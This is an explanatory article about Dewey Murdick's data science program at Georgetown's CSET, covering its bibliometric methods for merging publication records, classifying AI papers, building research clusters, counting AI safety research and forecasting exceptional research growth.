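# Dewey Murdick's data science program at CSET: measuring AI research through publications

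## Who Dewey Murdick is and what CSET's data program set out to do

Dewey Murdick is a former US government research manager who led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, from 2021 to 2025. He joined CSET at its founding in 2019 as its first director of data science. The program he started gathers records of the world's scholarly papers, uses an algorithm to sort them into roughly 100,000 groups of closely linked work, and publishes the results through free online tools such as the Map of Science. It is meant to show policymakers what researchers in AI and other fields are working on, where they work, and how fast each line of research is growing.

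The method is bibliometrics, the measurement of research through records of publications, authors, affiliations and citations. Bibliometricians can study hundreds of millions of papers because they count and link the short records that publishers and databases keep for each paper, and read almost none of the papers themselves.

### What one record holds

The table shows the main fields of a record, using one of Murdick's own papers as a sample. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tested a way to forecast which areas of research will grow unusually fast. The entries come from that paper, except the one for the funder, which is general.

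| Field | Content | What an analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | Phrases such as "research communities" and "forecasting growth" | The subject of the paper |
| Date | September 15, 2020 | Its place in a trend, such as the yearly number of papers on a subject |
| Authors | Richard Klavans, Kevin W. Boyack, Dewey A. Murdick | Who works on the subject, and with whom |
| Affiliations | SciTech Strategies, a company with addresses in Pennsylvania and New Mexico; CSET at Georgetown | The country and type of institution; here, a company working with a university |
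| References | Works on government horizon scanning, on disruptive technology and on how scientific communities form | The earlier research behind the paper; papers that share many references probably deal with related problems |
| Funder | An agency, foundation or company, where the authors name one | Who wanted the research done, for instance a military |

The paper's later influence is missing because nobody could know it in 2020, so an analyst has to find it in the records of later papers. For example, *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) cites the 2020 paper.

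These inferences can go wrong in simple ways. The machine-readable file of the 2020 paper also names Lutz Bornmann of the Max Planck Society in Germany, who edited the paper for the journal. A program that treated every name in the file as an author's would count an American paper as a German-American one. Other mistakes come from misinterpreting the data. An affiliation is an employer's address and doesn't establish an author's nationality. A citation doesn't prove that the authors used the work they cite, since Murdick and Klavans note that some citations are ceremonial, some are negative, and some follow personal networks. A stray error in one record hardly matters among hundreds of millions, but an error shared by all records of a certain kind is more serious because counting more of them doesn't average it out.

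### From the intelligence agencies to Georgetown

Murdick trained as a physicist and has a doctorate in engineering physics from the University of Virginia. He dates his first work of this kind to late 2004 and recalls people asking how it could possibly help them. Some told him that following the data was useful, but that he really needed to look where there was no data. He would point out that there was no data there to follow. The objection deserves a fuller answer, because governments and companies will not publish research they want to keep secret.

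Murdick made his first large attempt at the problem at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. He was the founding manager of its Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) program. Murdick (2010), in *FUSE*, presented the plan to prospective bidders on June 17, 2010. IARPA (2011) announced the start of the research on September 27, 2011, and the program ran until 2017. At the time, specialists looked for emerging technologies by hand, which was slow. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, they had too much data or too little, few controls on bias, and little systematic checking of their judgments against what later happened. FUSE paid several research teams to automate this work. The teams' software was meant to search scientific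 papers and patents in English and Chinese for signs of emergence, forecast two to five years ahead, and give analysts enough evidence to decide whether an area deserved a closer look.

The main difficulty was scoring the forecasts. Klavans and colleagues recount that the teams first tried ranking groups of documents by how strongly they seemed to be emerging, and compared the rankings with expert opinion. They also ranked technical terms and checked how often authors later used them. Growth rates were unreliable when the numbers were small, because a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled, but the increase may mean nothing. Results also depended on the threshold for counting something as "emerging". And information from later years leaked into the systems' training data, so some forecasts were based partly on the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

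According to Murdick and Klavans, none of the teams fully met the program's accuracy requirements before it ended. The 2020 paper attempted the same task again, and its forecasts reached the FUSE benchmark in six of nine broad fields.

After IARPA, Murdick was chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, where he helped oversee the department's research portfolio. He then became director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. His work there included Meta, a free search tool for scientific literature that existed before Facebook took that name. The initiative advertised the tool as a way to pinpoint relevant studies and find patterns across the literature on a scale no person could manage.

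Murdick was on the founding team of CSET, which launched in early 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA. Matheny left for the White House in early 2021, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that Murdick had taken over as interim director. By that August CSET was calling him director, and later executive director. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, succeeded him on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By August 2026 her title no longer included "interim".

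Murdick stayed at the university. Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick* describes him as a professor of the practice and senior fellow who studies how students can work with AI without losing the habit of critical thinking. His June 2026 paper gives his address as Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which includes CSET, but doesn't mention a CSET post. The paper continues the earlier research but uses OpenAlex, an open database of papers, instead of CSET's merged corpus, the deduplicated collection of scholarly records behind the Map of Science.

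### Murdick's case for the program

While he was director, Murdick explained his reasons to Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, who published an abridged transcript as *CSET: Breaking the Think Tank Mold*. Murdick complained that government agencies want to use data but have not prepared any. Someone has to spend years collecting records in a form that can be used to answer questions, and in his view Washington's policy institutions are not used to paying for that. He imagined that an official explaining a mistake to Congress would much rather say that the agency had studied the historical trends and been wrong than admit that it had been guessing.

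A 2024 study cited by Murdick and Klavans offers some outside support for this. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, looked at 79 program managers in seven agencies that account for over 90% of federal spending commitments on basic and applied research. The managers found new research directions mainly through conferences, workshops, reading and their peers.

Murdick told Schneider that a Pentagon program manager is an analyst's best friend while planning a project and an enemy once it is under way, though he admitted he was exaggerating a little. Good data may be unwelcome by then, because evidence that a nearly finished module won't work against any known threat means delays, higher costs and perhaps a lost promotion for the manager.

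His second argument was against relying on keywords, the usual way to search the literature. A search for "neural network" finds papers that contain those words, including some about actual neurons, and misses work on the same problem under another name. CSET grouped the papers first, then let users filter the groups. Murdick described a collection of about 240 million articles, some 90% of them in Chinese or English, which yielded around 240,000 research clusters (groups of closely linked papers). His team cut these to about 126,000 that were still active. Sliders let users pick out clusters with a lot of AI research, heavy industry involvement or military funding, and see which were growing fastest. Murdick called this a "contextual view", in which the user sees a whole area of research regardless of the vocabulary its papers use.

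Schneider asked why Google, which already ran a search engine for scholarly papers, had not built such a tool. Murdick answered that there was a market failure. He said a Defense Department planner would find the tool very useful, but there are too few such people for a company to spend millions on it. That seems right for defense planners but too strong as a general claim. Klavans and colleagues mention that the publisher Elsevier had already built clusters of this type into SciVal, its product for evaluating research. A company could evidently sell the technique, although the market had not supplied a version for security policy.

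### Money and independence

Most of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists grants of $55 million over five years in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, totaling $101.92 million. CSET announced the last increase as $42 million and also put the total for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million.

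Open Philanthropy made these grants under its program on risks from advanced AI, reasoning that governments would soon face decisions about AI and would need good advice. It also noted that the grant might be premature, that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early, and that the foundation would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left after about two years, and the $38.92 million grant followed within months, with Murdick in charge.

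Schneider put the annual budget at more than $10 million and the data team at nine people, who supported over 30 analysts. The money also let CSET buy commercial datasets that most academics and think tanks cannot afford.

Murdick told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or corporations, so that it could answer questions without a conflict of interest. When Schneider pressed him about CSET's remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, Murdick replied that there was a firewall: the funder had no editorial control and did not review whom CSET hired. Schneider was only partly persuaded. He said the dynamic is different when one person writes the check, whereas an institution like Brookings does not depend on a single donor. But he added that a think tank funded by many checks of $100,000 to $500,000 has trouble getting money for anything as odd as the Map of Science. He then moved on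 to another question, and Murdick did not return to the point. The firewall Murdick described covers hiring and the content of reports, but not the possibility that the funder loses interest, to which Schneider's remark about a single check also applies.

The statement about corporations and governments no longer holds. CSET's *Funding Policy* still describes the center as philanthropically funded, and Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, at $10 million or more. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is in the next band, which starts at $1 million. Apple, Microsoft, Google Research, Scale AI and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, are each listed at between $15,000 and $199,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia at less than $15,000. Two outside grants supported work on the clusters, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. One, from the Alfred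 P. Sloan Foundation, helped pay for labeling papers by emerging technology, and the other, from Google.org, supported writing cluster titles and summaries.

Some of these donors also appear in the research being measured. Of the ten AI-related clusters that Klavans and colleagues expected to grow fastest after 2018, Google's parent company Alphabet was the most active institution in three and Microsoft in one. A donor would find it hard to distort a count that an algorithm makes from publication records, but could more easily influence the choice of what to count.

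### The people and the tools

Murdick founded the program, but other people built much of it. Klavans and Boyack of SciTech Strategies had been mapping all of science from citation links for years, and the Emerging Technology Observatory credits the company and Murdick with helping to develop the idea and method of the clusters. Jennifer Melot implemented and automated the software that produces them. Ilya Rahkovsky worked on the method and developed the main metrics, and Autumn Toney also contributed to the metrics. Katherine Quinn later changed the method to use the text of papers as well as their citations. Zachary Arnold wrote the original documentation. James Dunham worked with Melot and Murdick on software for recognizing AI papers.

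The data team's early projects included CORD-19, a collection of scholarly articles on the coronavirus that CSET helped coordinate with the White House and several research groups in 2020. The public interface of the Map of Science followed in October 2021. In October 2022, CSET opened the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free platform for its data tools, with money from Open Philanthropy and the Musk Foundation. ETO launched with an updated Map of Science, the Country Activity Tracker for AI research, patents and investment, and the Supply Chain Explorer for advanced chips. In May 2023, CSET added the Research Almanac, which shows broad trends by country, institution and company for readers who don't want to search through clusters.

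CSET updated the map in December 2023, with just over 85,000 clusters (CSET 2023), and a new round of clustering in December 2025 produced about 91,000. The number depends on which papers are included and how small a cluster the team will accept, so the fall from Murdick's 126,000 does not mean that science has fewer subjects.

The platform has since expanded beyond research papers to include Scout, a tool for finding Chinese-language writing on science and technology; AGORA, a collection of AI laws and standards; and PATHWISE, which covers the technology workforce in different regions of the United States. In July 2026, ETO published its research clusters as a downloadable dataset, along with about 116,000 patent clusters, for which it is preparing a separate map.

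## Which documents count as papers, and which papers count as AI

Before CSET can count AI papers, it has to work out which records describe the same paper and which papers are about AI. One piece of research may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, with records in several databases. Researchers also disagree about what AI is, so two reasonable definitions can give very different totals.

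### How CSET merges records

The databases don't share a numbering system, so CSET's software has to compare the contents of the records. It first normalizes the text by converting variant forms of a character to a standard one, then stripping out accents, HTML tags, punctuation, numbers and spaces. "Café Culture, Part 2" becomes "CafeCulturePart", no matter how each database punctuated it.

The software then looks for matching fields. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021), which Murdick co-wrote, compared six fields: title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, references and DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication). It treated two records as the same paper if at least three fields matched.

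CSET has since changed the rule, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. Two records now match if they share a title, abstract, references or DOI, plus either another of those four fields, the year or the authors' surnames. This is looser than the 2021 rule, because any three of the six fields would still be enough and many pairs now are too. For example, a 2019 preprint and its 2020 journal version might have different DOIs and abstracts. If only the title and surnames match, the 2021 rule counts two papers and the current one counts one.

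The method wrongly merges some papers. Because the software deletes numbers, "Part 1" and "Part 2" of a study by the same authors end up with the same title and surnames, and the rule as written would treat them as one paper. CSET guards against a more common mistake by ignoring any title, abstract or DOI that occurs more than ten times, since these tend to belong to short or generic records. The team chose its method by testing variants on hand-checked pairs of records.

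The last step catches near-duplicates, such as two copies of an abstract that differ by one typo. The software joins the title and abstract, splits the text into overlapping three-character fragments, and condenses them into a short fingerprint called a simhash. Similar texts get similar fingerprints. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, two records from the same year count as one paper if their fingerprints differ in at most two places. The whole process works less well when a record lacks several fields, or when one database lists a title in English and another in Chinese.

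### What the citation filter removes

In 2021 Rahkovsky and colleagues reported 382.8 million records from four databases, which came to 237.6 million unique documents after merging. Of these, 108.9 million were articles with at least one citation or reference. CSET formed its research clusters from the 54.7 million articles that both cited other work and had been cited themselves, then attached most of the rest of the 108.9 million to those clusters.

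A map made of citation links can't include a document that has none. But the filter affects some languages much more than others, as these counts by title language show (in millions; a document can have titles in more than one language).

| Stage | All | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique documents | 237.6 | 159.9 | 33.5 | 4.7 | 12.1 |
| Articles with a citation link | 108.9 | 93.7 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
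| Core | 54.7 | 51.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The share with English titles rises from 67% to 94%, and the first cut removes about 96% of the Japanese-language documents. Rahkovsky and colleagues thought most of the removed documents were probably not scientific articles, because they had no references, citations or author affiliations. They also pointed out that most documents with a Japanese affiliation survived, since 3.7 million of the 4.5 million had a citation link.

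That is a good reason not to conclude from the table that Japanese science disappeared, since much of it appears in English. But it doesn't establish what the missing documents were. If the software fails to read a real article's references, the article looks the same as a document that never had any, and according to the same paper, reference matching is worse outside English. For CNKI, a large Chinese database of scholarly literature, the team had to build the citation links itself from the full texts. It matched about half of the references to non-Chinese work, compared with roughly 75% for Web of Science.

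### The sources change

The 2021 corpus combined CNKI with Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed that year. CSET later moved to OpenAlex, widely seen as Microsoft Academic Graph's replacement, and added The Lens, Semantic Scholar, the preprint repository arXiv and Papers with Code, a platform for machine learning papers. Web of Science was still a source in December 2024, but the Emerging Technology Observatory no longer lists it. The corpus now has more than 280 million articles from the five newer sources.

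CNKI was still a source in July 2023 but had been removed by the end of 2024. The Observatory says that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access sources of this kind. As a result, the share of unique documents with a Chinese title has fallen from 14% in 2021 to no more than 5% today, the share for Japanese, which is now the most common title language after English. Chinese researchers' papers in international journals remain, but many articles in domestic journals do not, so anyone who compares old and new counts of Chinese research may mistake the loss of a data source for a decline in research.

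Counts for recent years are less reliable for every country because databases take time to add new papers. The Observatory's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so an apparent slump at the end of a chart is weak evidence of a real decline. In addition, 51% of the articles have no abstract, so software that sorts papers by subject can use only their titles.

### Letting arXiv define AI

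The publisher Elsevier found AI hard to define with keywords. Its team collected 800,000 candidate terms from textbooks, patents, syllabi and news coverage, and cut them to 797. The outside experts it consulted could not agree on a set that was broad enough to cover the field but still specific to AI.

Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tell this story in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* to explain why they borrowed a definition of AI instead of writing their own. The definition comes from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags for their papers and editors review the choice. Six of the tags concern AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, robotics, and multiagent systems. An arXiv paper counts as AI if it has at least one of these tags. A paper from anywhere else counts if a model trained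 on arXiv predicts that it would have had one.

They started with SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019. About 107,000 of the roughly one million papers from that decade had an AI tag. On arXiv papers held back for testing, the model reached 83% precision (the share of selected papers that had an AI tag) and 85% recall (the share of tagged papers it selected). CSET's list of 100 keywords had 76% precision but only 43% recall, and their adaptation of Elsevier's method did little better, with 74% and 49%.

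The argument for borrowed labels is mostly practical. They come from people who know the work, they cost CSET nothing, and every new paper comes with them. Keyword lists become outdated. CSET's did best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote it, and steadily worse on earlier ones. An analyst who disagrees with the choice of tags can also add or drop one and see how much the results change. Dunham and colleagues left out information retrieval, which includes the study of search engines, although 42% of the papers in that category also had one of the six AI tags.

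One objection is that the classifier works only in English. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) recommended using the classifier for English text and a keyword search for Chinese. But they had not tested the Chinese keywords, and their results for English keywords were not encouraging.

arXiv is also an odd sample of science, strong in computing, mathematics and physics and thin in medicine and agriculture. Dunham and colleagues checked whether their models transferred to Web of Science by looking at places where the right answer was fairly obvious. The language-processing model flagged 98% to 99% of the papers from three language-processing conferences, and the artificial intelligence model flagged 96% of the *Journal of AI Research*. That is reassuring about the middle of the field and says little about its edges. They did not run the models on subject categories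 with little overlap with arXiv, and they left medicine and agriculture to future work. Those edges are now large. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the number of English-language papers on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 for 2019 to 2024, roughly a tenth of all AI research in English. CSET measured the classifier's precision and recall on arXiv papers, so nobody can read off from them how well it does on those 200,000.

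What authors mean by AI changes over time, and a model that learns from their tags changes with it. Dunham and colleagues see this as an advantage, and it is one for finding current work, but it makes growth harder to measure. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) found in *AI on AI* that 80% of the AI papers in their arXiv data were from 2018 or later, so a model trained on them has mainly learned what recent AI papers look like. If the model misses a larger share of older papers than of recent ones, growth will look faster than it was. Dunham and colleagues suggested comparing the results with those of models trained on separate periods.

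CSET still uses this method, but it has replaced the model with SPECTER, a language model that also learned from the citations between papers. It runs separate versions for AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity on articles from 2010 onward that have an English title or abstract. Any article tagged as vision, language processing or robotics automatically counts as AI.

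CSET no longer uses arXiv's tags for narrower subjects. To find papers on large language models or chips, it uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. In tests by Aiken and colleagues, this method had 88% precision and 100% recall for language-model papers, and 86% precision and 73% recall for chip papers.

### Four methods, five million papers

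Schoeberl and colleagues tested how much the choice of method matters. They identified AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward in four ways: by keyword, by arXiv classifier, by research cluster (all papers in any cluster where most were predicted to be AI) and by "field of study". The field-of-study method scores how similar a paper's text is to descriptions of academic fields drawn from Wikipedia and its sources. They checked each method against 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and against arXiv's own tags.

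| Method | AI papers found | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Recall on conference papers | F1 on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.5 million | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| Fields of study | 2.7 million | 41% | 44% | 71% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.7 million | 38% | 81% | 88% |
| Research clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 76% | 80% |

(F1 combines precision and recall in one score.) The four methods together selected about 5 million papers, but only 595,000 of them, or 12%, appeared in all four sets. Fields of study and the arXiv classifier each found 2.7 million papers, but only 56% of each set was in the other.

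The choice of method also affects the comparison between the United States and China, which policymakers in Washington ask about most. The American share of AI papers was 13% or 14% depending on the method, while the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. The keyword method found about 3.4 times as many AI papers from China as from the United States, and the arXiv classifier found 2.7 times as many. China leads either way, but switching methods between reports could make its lead appear to change considerably.

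The classifier performed best, but Schoeberl and colleagues acknowledge that it had an advantage because many of the conference papers were in its training data. The cluster method benefited too, since it relied on an earlier version of the same classifier. The conference test is also limited because every paper in it is supposed to be AI, so a program that labeled everything AI would score 100%.

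Not every paper in the test is about AI. Schoeberl and colleagues list five that the classifier rejected. One, from a 2013 conference on the World Wide Web, measured activity on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. The classifier was surely right to reject it, and the list of conferences was wrong to count it as AI. Others are harder to classify. A 2014 paper on correcting selection bias in statistical inference appeared at a conference of the main AI association, and a 2018 paper on optimization in networks appeared at NeurIPS, one of the top machine learning conferences. Both deal with mathematics that AI researchers use, and neither has to mention AI, so they are AI papers by venue but may not be by subject matter.

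Toney-Wails and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they used a different source of labels. They had OpenAI's GPT models label about 76,000 papers from across the sciences, and trained a classifier on those labels. It classified 82% of some 51,000 papers from the same 13 conferences as AI, compared with 73% for the arXiv-trained model. The arXiv-trained model did worst on the web conference and on SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, classifying only 21% of the papers from each as AI. Dunham and colleagues had deliberately left information retrieval out of their definition of AI, which makes these low scores less of a failure. The GPT-trained model may also just be more inclusive. By GPT's own labels, 30% of the papers it classified as AI were not AI. CSET still uses the arXiv-trained models for its corpus.

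A comparison from outside CSET also found that simple methods miss many AI papers. For *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, Lu and colleagues (2024) had two computer science students label 4,000 Web of Science papers, with an expert to settle disputes. The database's own "artificial intelligence" category had 93% precision but found only 33% of the AI papers. A well-regarded keyword search had 98% precision and found 67%. Their own model, which combined keywords, subject categories and SciBERT, had 92% precision and found 97%. But it was the only one of the three trained on papers labeled in the same way, so it had learned the students' idea of AI.

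Some of this disagreement is about what people want to count. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) follows the OECD in counting a computer vision paper only if OpenAlex also tags it as AI or machine learning. This keeps out papers that aren't about AI, but it also leaves out applied work. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) counts more broadly. It uses a language model to extract the sentences about methods from each abstract and then judge whether any of them mention AI, so a cancer study that used a neural network to read scans would count. Measuring how far AI has spread through science requires this broader kind of count, but a narrower one is better for finding out who is advancing AI.

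### AI safety, the hardest category

arXiv has no AI safety tag for ETO to use, so ETO wrote its own definition. A paper qualifies if it focuses on making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability, bias, monitoring and alignment with human values. It excludes research agendas and most work on privacy or public policy. A paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI would probably not count, but a paper presenting a method for making a system follow utilitarian values probably would.

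ETO staff applied this definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. Even with a detailed written definition, other CSET researchers who independently labeled 256 of the articles disagreed with the first label 25% of the time.

The team then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords, and used them to label a larger set that included 15,000 articles the staff had not read. A model trained on those labels achieved 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall when checked against the staff's judgments. This means that more than a quarter of the papers it selects are not safety papers, and it misses about a fifth of the papers that are. These errors largely cancel out in a total count. If the rates held everywhere, the true number of safety papers would be about 8% below the model's count.

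The model's test scores may not hold for AI research generally. The team drew some of its labeled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers were probably more common in the test, and precision falls when the papers a model is looking for are rarer. Suppose 2% of AI papers are about safety and the model finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly selects 1% of the other papers, its precision is only about 62%.

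ETO has published three rounds of figures on AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 safety papers for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. The latest round, for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 papers with American authors (21% of the total) and 6,772 with Chinese authors (12%), which implies about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. ETO's figures for AI in medicine imply about 2 million AI papers in English over the same years, so safety's share would be a little under 3%. The inputs are too rough to tell whether the share really rose from 2%.

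The count is good enough to show that safety, even broadly defined, is a small part of AI research. It is a poor measure of work on catastrophic risks, because a paper on gender bias in hiring software counts as much as one on keeping control of advanced systems. Semafor, a news site that covered ETO's findings, noted that some people in the field criticize this widening of the term "safety" and others welcome it. The count also leaves out papers published only in Chinese.

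Comparisons between rounds are risky. From one round to the next, the American share fell from 30% to 21% and the number of American papers fell from roughly 13,500 to 11,829, even though the new period dropped 2018 and added 2024, and American output was growing. A real decline can't explain that. A much more likely cause is that CSET changed both its data sources and the software that links authors to institutions in October 2025. Small gaps within a round are also unreliable. The classifier's mistakes could easily account for Germany's lead over the United Kingdom, 2,588 papers to 2,471.

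## How papers are grouped into research clusters and how their growth is forecast

The idea behind CSET's research clusters comes from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that scientists work in small communities of perhaps a hundred people, each formed around a shared problem. To find these communities, he suggested looking at who goes to the same specialist conferences, who sends drafts to whom, and whose papers cite each other. Klavans and colleagues used citations, which databases record for most of science, to group papers into what they called research communities.

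Because the groups consist of papers, a researcher can contribute to several at once or move between them. When a scalable way to make graphene appeared in 2004, several communities already working on graphite could adopt it quickly, and researchers moved to graphene from related subjects such as carbon nanotubes.

CSET originally defined a research cluster as a group of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. A cluster is much narrower than a field like computer vision, and its papers don't need to share a vocabulary, as papers in a keyword search do. A cluster may not have a clear subject. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) showed 17 clusters to six experts on military AI. The experts were surprised and interested by a cluster on detecting forged images, but learned nothing from one on deep neural networks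 because it was too general. They also had to read titles and abstracts to work out what each cluster was about. A subject that people think of as one, such as the control of driverless ground vehicles, may also be spread over several clusters.

### Building the 2021 clusters

Rahkovsky and colleagues started with the 54.7 million papers that had both references and citations, and the 1.4 billion citation links between them. They grouped the papers with the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a grouping with high modularity. Modularity is roughly the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. If 30% of links fall inside clusters and 10% would be expected to by chance, modularity is 0.2.

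The algorithm has a setting that controls how finely it divides the papers. The team tried 20 values and kept the one that came closest to its target of several hundred papers per cluster. That value produced 224,000 preliminary clusters, ranging in size from two papers to more than 20,000.

The team then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because these were noisy and changed from run to run. That left 126,915 clusters. The team assigned each leftover paper to the cluster with which it had the most citation links. A first pass placed 41 million papers, and a second placed another 9 million, because more of the papers they were linked to now had a cluster. The team left out about 4 million papers that had only weak links. The finished map had 104.9 million papers, or about 830 per cluster, and almost half of them were added after other papers had been used to define the clusters.

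### Are the clusters stable?

The Leiden algorithm is partly random, so Rahkovsky and colleagues ran it ten times for each of three periods and compared the results. Modularity averaged 0.183, with a standard deviation of 0.0018. They also tested the clusters using review articles, which they identified as papers with 100 to 1,000 references. A review usually covers one topic, so a good clustering should put many of its references in the same cluster as the review. On average, 24.3% of a review's references were in its cluster, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point.

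These results show that all the runs were about equally good, but two runs could divide computer vision quite differently and still get the same score. The Emerging Technology Observatory acknowledges that, without further precautions, different runs will often put the same article in different clusters. The 24.3% figure also suggests that a single cluster may not contain a whole literature, although reviews with hundreds of references do tend to cite widely.

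To deal with the instability more directly, CSET now runs the algorithm five times and discards any citation link between two papers that end up in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. It then clusters the papers again using the remaining links.

### The December 2025 rebuild

In December 2025 CSET began linking papers by their text as well as their citations. A multilingual language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. Two papers can therefore be linked even if neither cites the other, which should help with papers whose references are missing from the databases.

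The rebuild does less for very new research. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a paper can help form clusters only if it meets one of two conditions:

- It cites at least ten other articles and is more than four years old.
- It has at least one reference and one citation, and is more than 1,000 days old.

CSET then adds each remaining paper to the cluster with which it has the strongest connection. The age limits make the clusters more stable, but a subject that began two years ago can't form its own cluster. Probasco and Schoeberl had warned of a similar problem with the earlier map. CSET rebuilt that map about every two years, so very new research could sit inside an older cluster until the next rebuild. Their experts noticed that large language models were missing from the 17 clusters, which Probasco and Schoeberl attributed to their own selection criteria and the delay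 before discoveries appear in papers.

Users can't follow a cluster from one version of the map to the next. Each rebuild starts from scratch and assigns arbitrary identification numbers, so cluster 5167 in one version may be unrelated to cluster 5167 in another. Between rebuilds, CSET adds papers but doesn't create, split or merge clusters. The Emerging Technology Observatory therefore describes the map as a snapshot. Its growth figures are based on the publication dates of the papers now in each cluster, so they may not match what an analyst would have seen at the time.

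### What counts as exceptional growth

Klavans and colleagues measured growth in a cluster's share of all publications, so that a cluster doesn't appear to grow just because the database does. They compared the share in the target year, three years after the forecast, with the share in the cluster's best year so far:

annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

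A cluster's growth is exceptional if its share of papers rises by more than 8% a year, measured from its peak up to the forecast year. In a 2014 forecast, a cluster at its peak that year, with 10 of every million papers, would need more than about 12.6 per million by 2017. If it had peaked at 10 per million in 2012 and then slipped, it would need about 14.7, because the 8% would compound over five years instead of three. This rule excludes clusters that are only recovering from a dip. One cluster in the 2020 paper grew 14.8% a year from the forecast year but did not qualify because it grew only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak.

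The 8% threshold comes from business strategy, where analysts have long used 10% revenue growth to identify promising markets. Total publications grow about 2% a year, so a cluster whose share rises 8% a year publishes about 10% more papers each year. The threshold is a convention, and Klavans and colleagues admit that it may seem arbitrary. They concentrated on clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year because the growth rates of very small clusters are unreliable.

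### How the forecast works

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators with a probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and kept four. They measured each in standard deviations above or below the average cluster. The table shows the calculation behind the 2014 forecast for software defined networks, a way of managing computer networks through central software.

| Indicator | What it measures | Value | Weight | Contribution |
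|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | How recently the cluster's share peaked: 1 ÷ (years since peak + 1) | 3.47 | 0.292 | 1.013 |
| Paper vitality | How recent its papers are: the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) over ten years | 5.03 | 0.473 | 2.379 |
| Change in reference vitality | Whether its new papers cite more recent work than they used to | 0.54 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| Top journals | Number of its papers in the 250 leading journals, on a log scale | 3.12 | 0.113 | 0.353 |
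| **Score** | | | | **3.80** |

This was the highest score in computing, and the cluster went on to grow 45.9% a year. The score is only for ranking, so a value of 3.80 is neither a predicted growth rate nor a probability. Nearly 90% of the score comes from the first two indicators, so the formula gives high scores mainly to clusters that are young and still at their peak.

### Where the 25% threshold comes from

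FUSE, Murdick's earlier program at IARPA, used storm forecasts as a standard of accuracy that officials could understand. Good forecasters' predictions of major storms three days ahead are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms that occur.

Suppose forecasters predict 50 of 100 storms, and a third of their warnings are correct. They must have issued 150 warnings, so 100 were false alarms, and they missed 50 storms. The Critical Success Index (CSI) divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%. The index leaves out the calm days that the forecasters predicted correctly, because counting them would make any forecast of a rare event look good.

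Klavans and colleagues applied this standard to growth from 2014 to 2017. The CSI column below follows from their precision and recall.

| Field | Clusters | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35% | 51% | 26% |
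| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Civics (law, politics, economics) | 4,473 | 155 | 20% | 30% | 13% |

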